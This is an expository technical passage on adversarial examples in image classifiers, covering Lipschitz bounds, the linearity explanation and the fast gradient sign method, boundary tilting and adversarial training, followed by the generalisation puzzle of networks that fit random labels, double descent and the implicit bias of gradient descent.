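Somewhere between the pixels and the scores, a tiny change must become a decisive one. To see how much each layer could contribute, Szegedy and colleagues bounded its Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which it can stretch the distance between two inputs. ReLU never increases a distance. A layer $\mathrm{relu}(Wx+b)$ therefore stretches by at most the operator norm $\|W\|$, the largest factor by which the matrix lengthens any vector. Through successive layers the factors multiply:

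$$\|\Phi(x+r) - \Phi(x)\| \;\le\; \|W^{(L)}\| \cdots \|W^{(1)}\|\,\|W^{(0)}\|\;\|r\|.$$

The bounds were 2.75, 10, 7, 7.5 and 11 for AlexNet's five convolutional layers, and 3.12, 4 and 4 for the three layers after them. Their product is about 793,000, ignoring the network's normalisation steps.

A small product would guarantee that small changes cannot alter the answer. If the product is $P$ and the winning score leads all others by $g$, any change that alters the answer must have a length of at least $g/(\sqrt{2}\,P)$. The $\sqrt2$ allows for one score rising while another falls. For a lead of 10 and a product of 1, this minimum is about 7. With AlexNet's product it is only 0.000009, while the adversarial changes had a length of about 2.5. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) reviews the methods researchers have since built on such bounds to certify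 that no small change can alter a given answer.

A large product, however, does not prove that a network is fragile, as Szegedy and colleagues stressed. Suppose one layer multiplies its first input by 10 and its second by 0.1, and the next layer multiplies the first by 0.1 and the second by 10. Each layer has an operator norm of 10, so the bound is 100, but together they don't stretch any input. The bound is exact only if the direction each layer stretches most comes out as the direction the next layer stretches most.

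Scaman and Virmaux (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, showed that the product of the layers' norms can greatly overestimate a network's Lipschitz constant. They trained a ten-layer network with only two inputs, so that they could search the input space on a fine grid. The product was 19,248, while the steepest slope on the grid was 17.1. They also proved that computing the exact constant is NP-hard, even with a single hidden layer, so an efficient method is unlikely to exist.

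For AlexNet's convolutional layers, *On Lipschitz Bounds of General Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018) reports a product of about 2,510. The largest stretch in the immediate neighbourhood of any of 500 photographs was 1.44. Among a million pairs of different photographs, the largest ratio was 0.0073, about 200 times smaller again. Even modest stretching was evidently enough to change AlexNet's answer when an image was moved along its own most stretched direction, typically after a relative change of around 1%.

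Shalizi found the Lipschitz constant unpersuasive as an explanation because it describes the worst case anywhere in input space, while adversarial examples lie right beside ordinary images. Szegedy and colleagues acknowledged that the bound also has no bearing on transfer.

### Pockets

Szegedy and colleagues proposed a way to reconcile these failures with the networks' low test error. They suggested that adversarial examples occupy "pockets" of extremely low probability, so a test set would almost never include one and random sampling around an image would seldom find one. The pockets might still lie close to virtually every image, much as there are rational numbers arbitrarily close to every real number.

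*A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) illustrates the comparison with a classifier that labels numbers as positive or negative and gets only the rational ones wrong. A number drawn at random from an interval is irrational with probability one, so the classifier's risk is zero, but there are misclassified numbers arbitrarily close to every number.

This comparison cannot be literally true of a neural network. The scores are continuous functions of the input, so if the wrong class is strictly ahead at one point, it is also ahead at every point within some distance. Each adversarial example therefore lies in a region with some volume. Tabacof and Valle found that noise had to be considerably stronger than the adversarial change itself before altered images left these regions completely, although the regions around the original images were much more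 stable. The comparison also fits poorly with transfer, because separately trained networks would be unlikely to share errors at such exact points. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) made this objection within a year, in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, and traced the problem to linear behaviour instead.

The pockets' low probability would explain why tests miss them, but not why training produces them. Shalizi speculated that this happens because training rewards correct output at the training images, which have wide gaps around them, and doesn't constrain the function's small-scale behaviour in those gaps. That explains why a network can go wrong near an image, but not why networks trained on different digits go wrong there in the same way.

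## From 2014: linear behaviour as the cause

If separately trained networks make the same errors, the cause should be something they have in common. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* proposed that it is linearity. Over short distances, a network behaves much like a weighted sum of its inputs, and small changes to each input can add up to a large change in the sum if there are enough inputs. Researchers had previously speculated that the cause was the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks.

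### Small changes that add up

Take a weighted sum $w\cdot x$ of $n$ inputs and let an attacker change each input by at most $\varepsilon$. If $\eta$ is the list of changes, the new value is

$$w\cdot(x+\eta) = w\cdot x + w\cdot\eta.$$

The attacker does best by moving every input the full distance $\varepsilon$, upwards where the weight is positive and downwards where it is negative. That is the change $\eta = \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w)$, and it raises the output by

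$$\varepsilon\sum_{i=1}^{n}|w_i| = \varepsilon\, m\, n,$$

where $m$ is the average absolute weight. The max norm of the change stays at $\varepsilon$ however many inputs there are, but its effect grows with $n$.

An MNIST digit has 784 pixels. Suppose every weight is 0.05 or −0.05 and $\varepsilon$ is 0.1. If an attacker matches the sign of each pixel's change to the sign of its weight, each pixel adds 0.005 to the weighted sum, and together they add 3.92. If the attacker chooses the signs at random, most of the contributions cancel, and the typical shift is $0.005 \times \sqrt{784} = 0.14$. Both changes move every pixel by 0.1 and have an L2 norm of 2.8. But if the weighted sum is the difference between two logits, a shift of 3.92 can turn 88% confidence in one class into 88% confidence in the other, while a shift of 0.14 barely changes the confidence. This explains the 2013 finding that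 random noise does much less harm than an adversarial change.

Goodfellow and colleagues called the effect "accidental steganography", after the practice of hiding messages in pictures. A linear model has to respond to whatever signal lines up with its weights, even if the image contains other, much stronger signals. An ordinary digital image stores brightness in steps of 1/255, so a classifier shouldn't react to smaller changes. A weighted sum still does, because it has no threshold below which changes have no effect.

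### One step along the gradient

A deep network is not a weighted sum, but near a given input one can approximate it by one. Let $J(x)$ be the loss for the correct label, with the network's weights held fixed. For a small change $\eta$,

$$J(x+\eta) \approx J(x) + \nabla_x J\cdot\eta,$$

where $\nabla_x J$ is the gradient, the list of derivatives of the loss with respect to the pixels. The gradient now plays the part of $w$, so the most damaging change within the limit is

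$$\eta = \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J).$$

This is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). It needs one backpropagation pass, whereas the 2013 search needed an optimisation for each image. For a two-class linear classifier, no other change within the same max-norm limit does more damage. In a ReLU network, the logits are affine only up to the nearest region boundary, so a step that crosses it is not guaranteed to do the most damage.

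Goodfellow and colleagues had reason to expect the guess to be good. Designers choose ReLUs because nearly linear functions are easy to train. They choose maxout units, which output the largest of several weighted sums, for the same reason. They usually tune even sigmoid networks to stay in the middle of the S-shaped curve, where it is almost straight.

On MNIST, with $\varepsilon = 0.25$, the step made softmax regression (a linear classifier) misclassify 99.9% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 79.3%. A maxout network misclassified 89.4% of them, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, a convolutional maxout network misclassified 87.15% of the altered photographs at $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and gave the wrong labels an average probability of 96.6%.

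Moving every pixel by 0.25 is about four times the distortion that the 2013 search needed on similar digits, and it is plainly visible. Goodfellow and colleagues defend the choice by arguing that MNIST pixels are essentially ink or no ink, so a shift of a quarter of the range shouldn't change how anyone reads the digit. That makes it a fair test of the classifier, but weaker evidence about imperceptible changes. Their photograph example is closer to the original phenomenon. A step of 0.007, equal to the smallest brightness difference in the 8-bit image, changed the label given by GoogLeNet, a large ImageNet classifier.

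"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" also plots the ten logits of a maxout network as a digit is moved back and forth along its gradient-sign direction. The curves are visibly piecewise linear, and the network keeps giving wrong labels across wide ranges of perturbation size. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that errors lie in small pockets scattered among correct answers.

### Why the same change fools other networks

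On the linear account, the direction of a change matters more than the exact point it leads to. Any change that has a positive dot product with the gradient raises the loss, and a long enough one alters the network's answer. Adversarial examples should therefore fill broad regions. Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) support this for CIFAR-10 networks in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*. They found that the decision boundary stays close to test images throughout subspaces of up to 50 dimensions. On this account, two networks whose gradients point in similar directions will also be vulnerable to many of the same changes.

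Different networks often give an altered image the same wrong label. Goodfellow and colleagues suggested that this happens because the networks all resemble the linear classifier that the same data would produce. Training that classifier on a different sample gives much the same result, because learning generalises. If they are right, the transfer of adversarial images between networks trained on different halves of the MNIST training set is a by-product of generalisation.

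They tested this by altering digits to fool a deep maxout network and giving them to two shallow models, softmax regression and an RBF (radial basis function) network. An RBF network's units respond only near a stored point, like the Gaussian kernels of the earlier section. Among the digits that maxout got wrong, softmax regression gave the same wrong label 54.6% of the time and the RBF network 16.0%. Much of that gap arises because softmax regression makes more mistakes. Among only the digits that each shallow model also got wrong, softmax regression matched maxout's label 84.6% of the time and the RBF network 54.3%.

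So the linear model predicts the deep network's errors better. But the RBF network's 54.3% is still far above the 11% expected from random choice among the nine wrong digits. Goodfellow and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the RBF network also has a strong linear component. It could equally be that some digits look alike, so that any model that misclassifies an altered 4 tends to label it a 9. They claim only that linear behaviour explains a significant share of transfer.

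Another check is to average the outputs of several networks, which should cancel errors peculiar to any one of them. An average of twelve maxout networks that differed only in their random seeds still had an error rate of 91.1% when the step was aimed at the whole group, and 87.9% when it was aimed at a single member. The twelve networks evidently share the weakness that the step exploits.

### Training on altered digits

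Because the sign step is so cheap, one can recompute it for every training example at every stage of training. Goodfellow and colleagues gave the original and the altered input equal weight:

$$\tilde J(x) = \tfrac12 J(x) + \tfrac12 J\big(x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J)\big).$$

Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, worked out what this does when $\varepsilon$ is small. The step raises the loss by $\varepsilon\|\nabla_x J\|_1$, where $\|\cdot\|_1$ is the sum of absolute values, so that

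$$\tilde J(x) \approx J(x) + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\|\nabla_x J\|_1.$$

Training on the altered images therefore amounts to penalising steep gradients at the training images. Ordinary training contains no such term.

With this objective, the maxout network's error rate on sign-step digits fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training with random noise of the same size instead left the error at 86.2% when $\varepsilon$ was added or subtracted at random for each pixel, and at 90.4% when the noise was drawn uniformly from $[-\varepsilon, \varepsilon]$. Because of the cancellation worked out above, a random change has almost no component along the gradient, so it seldom produces a harder example.

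In this experiment, adversarial training made the network less fragile and also improved its accuracy on new, unaltered digits. For a network with 1,600 units per layer, the test error was 1.14% without adversarial training and averaged 0.782% over five runs with it.

The adversarially trained network's average confidence in its remaining errors was still 81.4%. The 17.9% error rate also seems to understate its weakness, because it misclassified 19.6% of digits altered for the original network, slightly more than of those altered for itself. If its loss were close to linear over a step of 0.25, its own gradient would give a more damaging direction than the original network's. A search that took several steps might well have found more errors.

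### Linear units and RBF units

The networks so far all consist of units that are linear or nearly so. Goodfellow and colleagues compared them with RBF units, which in their simplest form compute

$$e^{-\beta\|x-\mu\|^2}.$$

This is the Gaussian kernel, centred at $\mu$ with its width set by $\beta$. Bengio and colleagues had criticised its locality in 2005.

An example with one input shows how linear and RBF units behave away from their training examples. Suppose typical members of a class have the value 1 and typical non-members −1. Both a linear unit with a sigmoid output, $1/(1+e^{-2x})$, and an RBF unit, $e^{-(x-1)^2}$, separate the two groups.

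| Input | Linear unit | RBF unit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.88 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.998 | 0.018 |
| 10 | more than 0.99999999 | practically 0 |

If an input of 3 is an unusually strong example of the class, the linear unit detects it and the RBF unit misses it. But the linear unit also responds more strongly to an input of 10 than to any real example, even if that input is nonsense, which the RBF unit would reject. Goodfellow and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between recall, the share of true cases a unit detects, and precision, the share of its detections that are correct. Linear units have high recall because they respond to everything in a certain direction, and for the same reason they respond too strongly to unfamiliar inputs. RBF units are precise but generalise poorly, because they can handle hardly any transformation of the input.

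The paper's measurements on MNIST follow this pattern. The researchers applied the sign step with $\varepsilon = 0.25$ to test digits. They also fed the classifiers 10,000 images of Gaussian noise, which lay far outside both the normal range of pixel values and the data manifold. On these images, they counted an error whenever any class received a probability above 0.5.

| Classifier | Error after sign step | Average confidence when wrong | Error on noise | Average confidence when wrong |
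|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax regression | 99.9% | 79.3% | 59.8% | 70.8% |
| Maxout network | 89.4% | 97.6% | 98.35% | 92.8% |
| RBF network | 55.4% | 1.2% | 0% | none wrong |

The RBF network's average confidence on unaltered digits was 60.6%, so a confidence of 1.2% in effect amounts to no classification. Its confidence can be this low for every digit at once because its outputs, unlike softmax probabilities, need not add up to one. However, replacing the maxout network's softmax with ten independent yes-or-no outputs reduced its error rate on noise only to 68%.

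The RBF network still misclassified more than half of the altered digits, though with low confidence, so Goodfellow and colleagues overclaim when they call RBF networks "naturally immune". Their attack also takes a single straight step, which works best against linear functions, so it is a weaker test of strongly curved ones.

The 2014 linear explanation was the first to directly link extrapolation (confident answers off the data manifold) to adversarial vulnerability. The argument for deep networks had been that they can be right about inputs unlike any of their training examples. To do that, their units must respond to inputs they were not trained on. A linear unit does this in the simplest way, by continuing in a straight line, and nothing in the training data limits how far that line extends.

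It is less clear whether one has to choose between the two. With a linear classifier one does, because it cannot be constant around each training point and still give different points different labels. A network with a hidden layer can represent such a function if it is large enough. For Goodfellow and colleagues, the difficulty was in training. They tried deep RBF networks and other models with quadratic units, but every model curved enough to resist the attack fitted even its training data badly. They concluded that "models that are easy to optimize are easy to perturb", and hoped that better optimisation methods might remove the conflict.

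### Linear classifiers that resist

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, argued that linearity and many input dimensions are not enough to produce adversarial examples. Their counterexample uses two classes of 100-by-100-pixel images. The left half of each image is random noise, and the right half is black in one class and white in the other. They trained a linear SVM on 5,000 images of each class, and it learned to ignore the left half and weight all the pixels in the right half about equally.

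To cross the boundary, an attacker has to change each of the 5,000 pixels on the right by 0.5, which turns that half of the image grey. A person would also say that such an image lies between the two classes, so the classifier's boundary cases are not adversarial, even though it is exactly linear and has 10,000 inputs. Its score does shift by $\varepsilon m n$, as the formula predicts, but the gap between the two classes' scores also grows with $n$.

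Tanay and Griffin made this into a general objection. If the weights and pixel values keep the same distribution as an image gets larger, $w\cdot x$ grows in proportion to the shift. They enlarged MNIST images of 3s and 7s from 28 by 28 pixels to 200 by 200, which multiplied the number of inputs by about 50. Linear SVMs had an error rate of 2.7% at both sizes. To make the SVMs misclassify 99% of the test digits, they needed a change with an L2 norm of 4.6 for the small images and 31 for the large ones. Dividing these norms by the square root of the number of pixels gives 0.16 and 0.155, so the larger images were no easier to attack in any way a viewer would notice.

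Simon-Gabriel and colleagues reached a different conclusion about input size. Before training, engineers usually scale a layer's random weights in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$, where $n$ is the number of inputs, so that the typical size of its outputs doesn't depend on $n$. If the number of pixels in the worked example rises fourfold to 3,136, the weights fall from 0.05 to 0.025 and the aligned change shifts the output by 7.84. That is twice the original 3.92, whereas with fixed weights the shift would be four times as large. The effect of random signs stays at 0.14. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved that almost all standard feedforward architectures show the same growth with $\sqrt n$ before training. In their experiments the growth persisted after training, but it weakened and eventually disappeared as they penalised steep gradients more strongly.

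That last finding partly reconciles the two results. Tanay and Griffin had regularised their SVMs more heavily than was best for accuracy. Also, an enlarged digit contains many more pixels but hardly any more information, so a good weight vector for the small image is still good when stretched. Having many inputs makes a classifier fragile only if a large part of its weight vector is unrelated to the difference between the classes, and in the half-image problem no such part exists.

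### The tilted boundary

Tanay and Griffin offered another explanation for the useless part. Training determines where the class boundary crosses the data manifold but has little effect on the angle at which it crosses. A boundary almost parallel to the manifold still separates the data correctly, but every data point is then close to it.

The classifier $\mathrm{sign}(x_1 + 10x_2)$ from the first section is an example of this. All its data lie on the line $x_2 = 0$. A vertical boundary, with weight vector (1, 0), would be 0.5 away from the point (0.5, 0). The actual weight vector, (1, 10), is at an angle of 84.3° to (1, 0), so the actual boundary is only $0.5 \times \cos 84.3° \approx 0.05$ away, a tenth of that distance, although both boundaries classify the data equally accurately.

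Tanay and Griffin compared linear classifiers with the nearest centroid classifier, which assigns each input to the class whose average image is closer. They measured the strength of a classifier's adversarial examples by the angle between its weight vector and that of the nearest centroid classifier. A large tilt of the boundary can leave almost every predicted label unchanged even if the data vary slightly in the direction of the tilt. Suppose the data are normally distributed, with a variance of 1 in the direction that separates the classes and one millionth in another direction. Increasing the tilt along the second direction from 9° to 81° changes the predicted label of only 0.2% of the data, but brings the boundary about six times closer to the class averages.

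They traced the tilt to overfitting. In the half-image problem, they replaced 5% of the images with pure noise so that no classifier could get everything right. An SVM that allowed some training errors tilted by about 3°. One that had to fit every training image did so by tilting 87°, using accidental features of the noise images to separate them. The changes that fooled it were barely visible and resembled static, as do those that fool deep networks on photographs. On the 3s and 7s, gradually weakening the regularisation raised the angle from about 4° to 83°. Test error was lowest at an intermediate angle, so some tilt improved accuracy and the rest was overfitting.

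Tanay and Griffin conjectured from this resemblance that adversarial examples in deep networks come from a nonlinear form of the same overfitting. In the 2013 experiments, however, adversarial examples transferred between networks trained on different halves of the training digits, which is evidence against overfitting as the whole cause. A boundary tilted along directions in which all digits vary little could explain the transfer, but then something other than the particular training sample must determine which way the boundary tilts.

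Regularisation was not a general cure either. When Tanay and Griffin rescaled the MNIST data so that every direction had equal variance, a common preprocessing step, the tilt was almost 90° even at the level of regularisation that gave the best accuracy. The classifier misclassified only 1.5% of normal digits, but a change of the order of $10^{-18}$ was enough to fool it. Tanay and Griffin did not know how to regularise a deep network properly. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) conjectures that adversarial training does this by removing the tilt along directions of low variance.

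### How far the straight stretch reaches

Both explanations treat the network as nearly linear around an image, and several results support this as a first approximation. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that the average size of a network's gradient closely predicts its vulnerability, and that the linear estimate remains quite accurate even for attacks that take many steps. They also found that gradients at training images differed markedly from those at test images, and suggested that away from the training set networks may revert to the steepness they had before training. If so, a network's accuracy would generalise to new images better than its insensitivity to small changes.

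In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) object that linearity has trouble explaining why attacks with many steps do better than attacks with one. If the loss were linear throughout the permitted range, the first step would already be the best, so recomputing the gradient would not improve the attack. They add that researchers still haven't agreed on why adversarial examples exist. *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* (2026) nevertheless measures how linear a network is by how much accuracy it loses to a sign step. This assumes the linear explanation is correct, since a steep function will lose accuracy to the same step whether or not it is linear.

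Johnson and Rim (2026), in *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions*, put a local description of this kind to a more specific test. They start from the fact that $\mathrm{relu}(z)$ is the average of $z$ and $|z|$, taken entry by entry. Since $z$ and $|z|$ have the same length, a single reflection turns one into the other. It follows that

$$\mathrm{relu}(z) = z - (v\cdot z)\,v,$$

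where $v$ is a vector of length 1 pointing along $z - |z|$. For $z = (1, -3, -4)$, the vector $v$ is $(0, -0.6, -0.8)$ and $v\cdot z$ is 5. Subtracting $5v$ gives $(1, 0, 0)$, which is indeed $\mathrm{relu}(z)$. At a given input, then, the whole nonlinearity of a layer amounts to removing one direction.

Substituting this formula for every ReLU layer splits the network into a fixed affine map and a correction that depends on only a few input directions, at most one for each ReLU layer. Multiplying each $v$ back through the earlier weight matrices gives these directions without computing any gradient. A convolutional network trained on MNIST, with its pooling layers rewritten as ReLUs, had seven such directions in a 784-dimensional input space.

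Johnson and Rim attacked this network with AutoAttack, a standard collection of strong attacks, and allowed changes of up to 10% of the image's L2 norm. The attacks succeeded on 28.01% of the test digits. They then removed the part of each adversarial change that lay along the seven directions, and the network still misclassified only 9.20% of the digits. When they removed seven random directions instead, it misclassified 25.42%. About two thirds of the successful attacks thus depended on a subspace that one can calculate from the weights and a single forward pass.

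A random subspace is a weak baseline because it contains almost none of the gradient. Comparing the seven directions with the gradient itself would show whether the expansion captures more than steepness. The directions also made poor attacks when used one at a time. They fooled the network on 0.64% of the digits at the normal limit, and on 7.79% with changes of up to three times that limit, compared with 1.88% for random directions at the larger limit. One reason is that the expansion does not use the label. It identifies inputs to which the network is sensitive, but the nearest class boundary may lie in another direction.

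The description also becomes inaccurate away from the image, because $v$ is specific to one input. In the example above, adding $(0, 0.4, -0.3)$ to $z$ leaves the true ReLU output at $(1, 0, 0)$, but the formula with the old $v$ gives $(1, 0.4, -0.3)$. Larger changes also switch neurons on and off, which alters the affine map.

Johnson and Rim trained a network to keep its answer stable along the directions that the expansion predicts for its outputs. Against changes of up to 2% of the image's norm, it was about as robust as a network adversarially trained with three gradient steps per update. At 15%, its accuracy under attack was 60.33%, compared with 76.03% for a network trained with forty steps. Under a max-norm limit of 0.15, which on MNIST permits changes with an L2 norm of up to 4.2, the accuracies were 12.57% and 47.76%. They tested only MNIST and do not claim that the same few directions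 would suffice for larger images.

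## From 2016: why networks that can fit random labels still generalise

Tanay and Griffin blamed adversarial examples on overfitting, even though deep networks classify most new images correctly. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016) showed that learning theory could not explain this success. In that paper and in the theory that followed, a "new" image is another one drawn from the same distribution as the training images.

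### Training on random labels

CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training photographs in ten classes. Zhang and colleagues replaced every label with one drawn at random, so one frog might be labelled a truck and the next a ship. They trained standard networks on these labels without changing any settings. Nothing about a photograph now predicted its label, so a network could get the labels right only by memorising them.

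| Network | Weights | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception (convolutional) | 1,649,402 | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
| Small AlexNet (convolutional) | 1,387,786 | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Three hidden layers of 512 neurons | 1,735,178 | 52.39% | 100% | 10.48% |
| One hidden layer of 512 neurons | 1,209,866 | 50.51% | 99.34% | 10.61% |

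All four networks memorised more than 99% of the random labels and then did no better than chance on the test set. On ImageNet, with 1.28 million photographs and 1,000 classes, a larger Inception network learned 95.20% of the random labels. Training took only a small constant factor longer than on true labels. The CIFAR-10 networks could also fit labels attached to pure Gaussian noise.

When the group randomised only some of the labels, the networks still fitted every label, and test error rose steadily towards 90% as the share of random labels grew. The networks evidently learned the pattern in the correct labels while memorising the wrong ones.

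The results in the table come from training without regularisation, which is any deliberate restraint on fitting, such as weight decay or training on randomly cropped copies of the images. Adding both raised the small Inception's test accuracy on true labels from 85.75% to 89.05%. On ImageNet, regularisation raised accuracy from 59.80% to 77.84%, mostly because of training on altered copies of the images. Regularisation helps, but the networks generalised without it. It also doesn't prevent memorisation, since the ImageNet network still learned 91.18% of the random labels with weight decay and dropout switched on.

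### Why bounds based on capacity say nothing

Classical learning theory explains generalisation by limiting the class $\mathcal{H}$ of functions from which training can choose. Its central result is a bound that holds, with high probability, for every function $h$ in the class at once:

$$R(h) \;\le\; \hat R(h) + \varepsilon(\mathcal{H}, n).$$

$R(h)$ is the error rate on fresh draws and $\hat R(h)$ the error rate on the $n$ training examples. The allowance $\varepsilon$ (unrelated to the perturbation size) shrinks as $n$ grows. It increases with the capacity of the class, which is roughly its ability to fit arbitrary labels. One measure of capacity is the Rademacher complexity,

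$$\mathbb{E}_\sigma\Big[\sup_{h\in\mathcal{H}}\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \sigma_i\,h(x_i)\Big],$$

where each $\sigma_i$ is the result of a coin toss, +1 or −1, and $h$ also outputs +1 or −1. If the class contains a function to match every sequence of tosses, the value is 1, the maximum. The experiment with random labels is close to a direct measurement of this quantity.

On random labels, the small Inception had a training error of 0 and a test error of 90%, so $\varepsilon$ must be at least 0.9. $\varepsilon$ depends only on the class, the number of examples and sometimes the images. Zhang and colleagues changed none of these when they randomised the labels, so $\varepsilon$ is the same for the true labels. The bound therefore cannot guarantee a test error below about 90% on the true labels, which is the error rate of random guessing, although the network's actual test error was 14%.

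Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor*, point out that the networks in the experiment reached the memorising solutions by ordinary training, so the part of the class that training can reach must be large too. This also rules out the possibility that training can reach only a small part of the class, with a low capacity.

Memorisation doesn't even need many weights. Zhang and colleagues proved that a ReLU network with one hidden layer and $2n + d$ weights can give any outputs at all on $n$ different inputs with $d$ values each. The construction first projects the inputs onto a line on which no two coincide, then places one neuron's corner just before each point. Suppose the points are 1, 2 and 3, the corners are at 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5, and the labels are +1, −1 and +1. Only the first neuron is active at point 1, so its output weight must be 2. At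 point 2 it contributes 3, so the second neuron must bring the total down to −1, which requires a weight of −8. The third neuron then needs a weight of 16. The result is

$$f(x) = 2\,\mathrm{relu}(x-0.5) - 8\,\mathrm{relu}(x-1.5) + 16\,\mathrm{relu}(x-2.5).$$

It fits all three labels but swings to −4 between the second and third points. So networks that fit the training data but behave badly elsewhere do exist, though training on true labels rarely produces them.

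### Double descent

The traditional advice was to choose a model of medium size. As a model grows, its test error first falls, because it can represent more of the pattern, and then rises, because it begins to fit noise. The graph of test error against size is therefore U-shaped. *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off* (Belkin, Hsu and colleagues, 2018) showed what can happen to test error when models grow beyond the range of sizes covered by the U.

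Belkin and colleagues trained networks on 10,000 MNIST digits. Each network had one hidden layer of $N$ wave-shaped neurons with random, fixed weights, and only the output coefficients were adjustable. As $N$ grew, test error first fell and then rose in the usual U shape. It peaked sharply at $N = 10{,}000$, the interpolation threshold, where the network could just fit the training data exactly but had no predictive ability. With more neurons, test error fell again, eventually below the lowest point of the U. They named the whole curve "double descent".

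The peak occurs at $N = n$, where there are as many coefficients as equations, so only one solution fits, however extreme it is. Beyond this threshold, infinitely many solutions fit, and Belkin and colleagues always chose the one whose coefficients had the smallest L2 norm.

A case with one training example, whose target is 1, shows the difference. If the network has a single feature with the value 0.1 on that example, its coefficient has to be 10, and on a new input where the feature is 0.5 the output is 5. If the network also has a second feature, with the value 1 on both inputs, the smallest coefficients that fit are 0.099 and 0.990, and the output on the new input is 1.04. The norm of the coefficients falls from 10 to about 1 because the second feature supplies most of the output on the training example. In an experiment with ten points on a line, going from 40 random ReLU neurons to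 4,000 likewise lowered the norm from about 695 to 159 and made the fitted curve visibly smoother.

Belkin and colleagues found a similar curve when they trained both layers of a ReLU network on 4,000 images of digits. With ten outputs per image, fitting every output exactly takes about 40,000 weights, or some 50 hidden neurons, and test error peaked near that size. The same calculation gives about a billion weights for ImageNet, more than many ImageNet networks had, but memorising labels takes fewer because the correct class only needs the highest score.

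Preetum Nakkiran and colleagues extended these findings to deeper networks in 2019. Instead of counting weights, they measured a training procedure's effective model complexity, the largest number of examples it can fit almost perfectly. As *Understanding the Double Descent Phenomenon in Deep Learning* (2024) explains, they hypothesised that increasing this complexity may increase test error when it is close to $n$. Training for longer also increases the complexity, so test error can fall, rise and fall again within a single training run.

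*On the Bias-Variance Tradeoff* (2019) traces double descent in simple linear models back to work from 1995. The effect doesn't occur in every setting. According to *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025), we should no longer expect it with early stopping and stochastic gradient descent, and it generally doesn't appear in studies of how language models improve with size.

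The number of weights may also be a poor measure of complexity. *Deep Learning Through A Telescoping Lens* (2024) estimates the effective number of parameters that a network uses on unseen inputs, and finds that bigger networks do not necessarily learn more complex functions. By that measure, there is little conflict with the old U-shaped curve. This still leaves unexplained why a larger network learns a simpler function when nothing explicitly requires it to.

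### What gradient descent selects

One proposed explanation is that gradient descent tends to find certain kinds of solutions. This tendency is called an implicit bias because it is not written into the loss.

Belkin and colleagues imposed the smallest-norm rule, but in a linear model with squared error, gradient descent follows it automatically. If the weight vector starts at zero, every step adds a multiple of some training input, so the final $w$ is a combination of training inputs. Any other exact fit has the form $w + v$, where $v\cdot x_i = 0$ for every training input. This makes $v$ perpendicular to $w$, so

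$$\|w+v\|^2 = \|w\|^2 + \|v\|^2,$$

and $w$ is the shortest vector that fits.

Zhang and colleagues, who pointed this out, also gave a reason not to rely on it too much. They fitted all the MNIST training labels exactly with a smallest-norm solution and got a test error of 1.2%. Preprocessing the digits with a wavelet transform halved the error to 0.6% but raised the norm from about 220 to 390. A small norm may help to choose among solutions in one representation, but it doesn't predict which representation will generalise better.

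Classifiers usually train with cross-entropy, which behaves differently because no finite weights bring it to zero. Take a linear classifier for two classes with labels $y_i = \pm1$, and let $m_i = y_i\,w\cdot x_i$, which is positive when example $i$ is on the correct side of the boundary. The loss is

$$L(w) = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \log\!\big(1+e^{-m_i}\big).$$

Suppose the data are separable, meaning that some $w$ makes every $m_i$ positive. This is typical when there are more input dimensions than examples. Doubling such a $w$ doubles every $m_i$ and reduces the loss further, so gradient descent makes $w$ longer without end. The labels, however, depend only on the direction of $w$. To see where the direction settles, look at the step that gradient descent takes, which is proportional to

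$$-\nabla L(w) = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \frac{y_i\,x_i}{1+e^{m_i}}.$$

When $m_i$ is large, example $i$ pulls with a strength of about $e^{-m_i}$. Write $w = r\,u$, where $r$ is the length of $w$ and $u$ its direction. If two examples lie at distances 1 and 1.5 from the boundary, the nearer one pulls $e^{0.5r}$ times as hard. That is 12 times at $r = 5$ and about 22,000 times at $r = 20$. Eventually only the examples nearest to the boundary matter, and because $w$ is the sum of all past pulls, its direction approaches

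$$w \;\propto \sum_{i\ \text{nearest}} \alpha_i\,y_i\,x_i, \qquad \alpha_i \ge 0.$$

This is exactly the condition that identifies the solution of

$$\min_w \|w\|_2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad y_i\,w\cdot x_i \ge 1 \ \text{ for all } i.$$

The distance from this classifier's boundary to the nearest example, called the margin, is $1/\|w\|_2$, so the shortest $w$ gives the largest margin. Gradient descent thus arrives at the same maximum-margin classifier that a support vector machine is designed to find. The sketch above assumes that the direction of $w$ converges. *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (Vardi, 2022) describes the proof of this by Daniel Soudry and colleagues. Older theorems show that linear classifiers with a large margin generalise well, which completes the explanation for this case.

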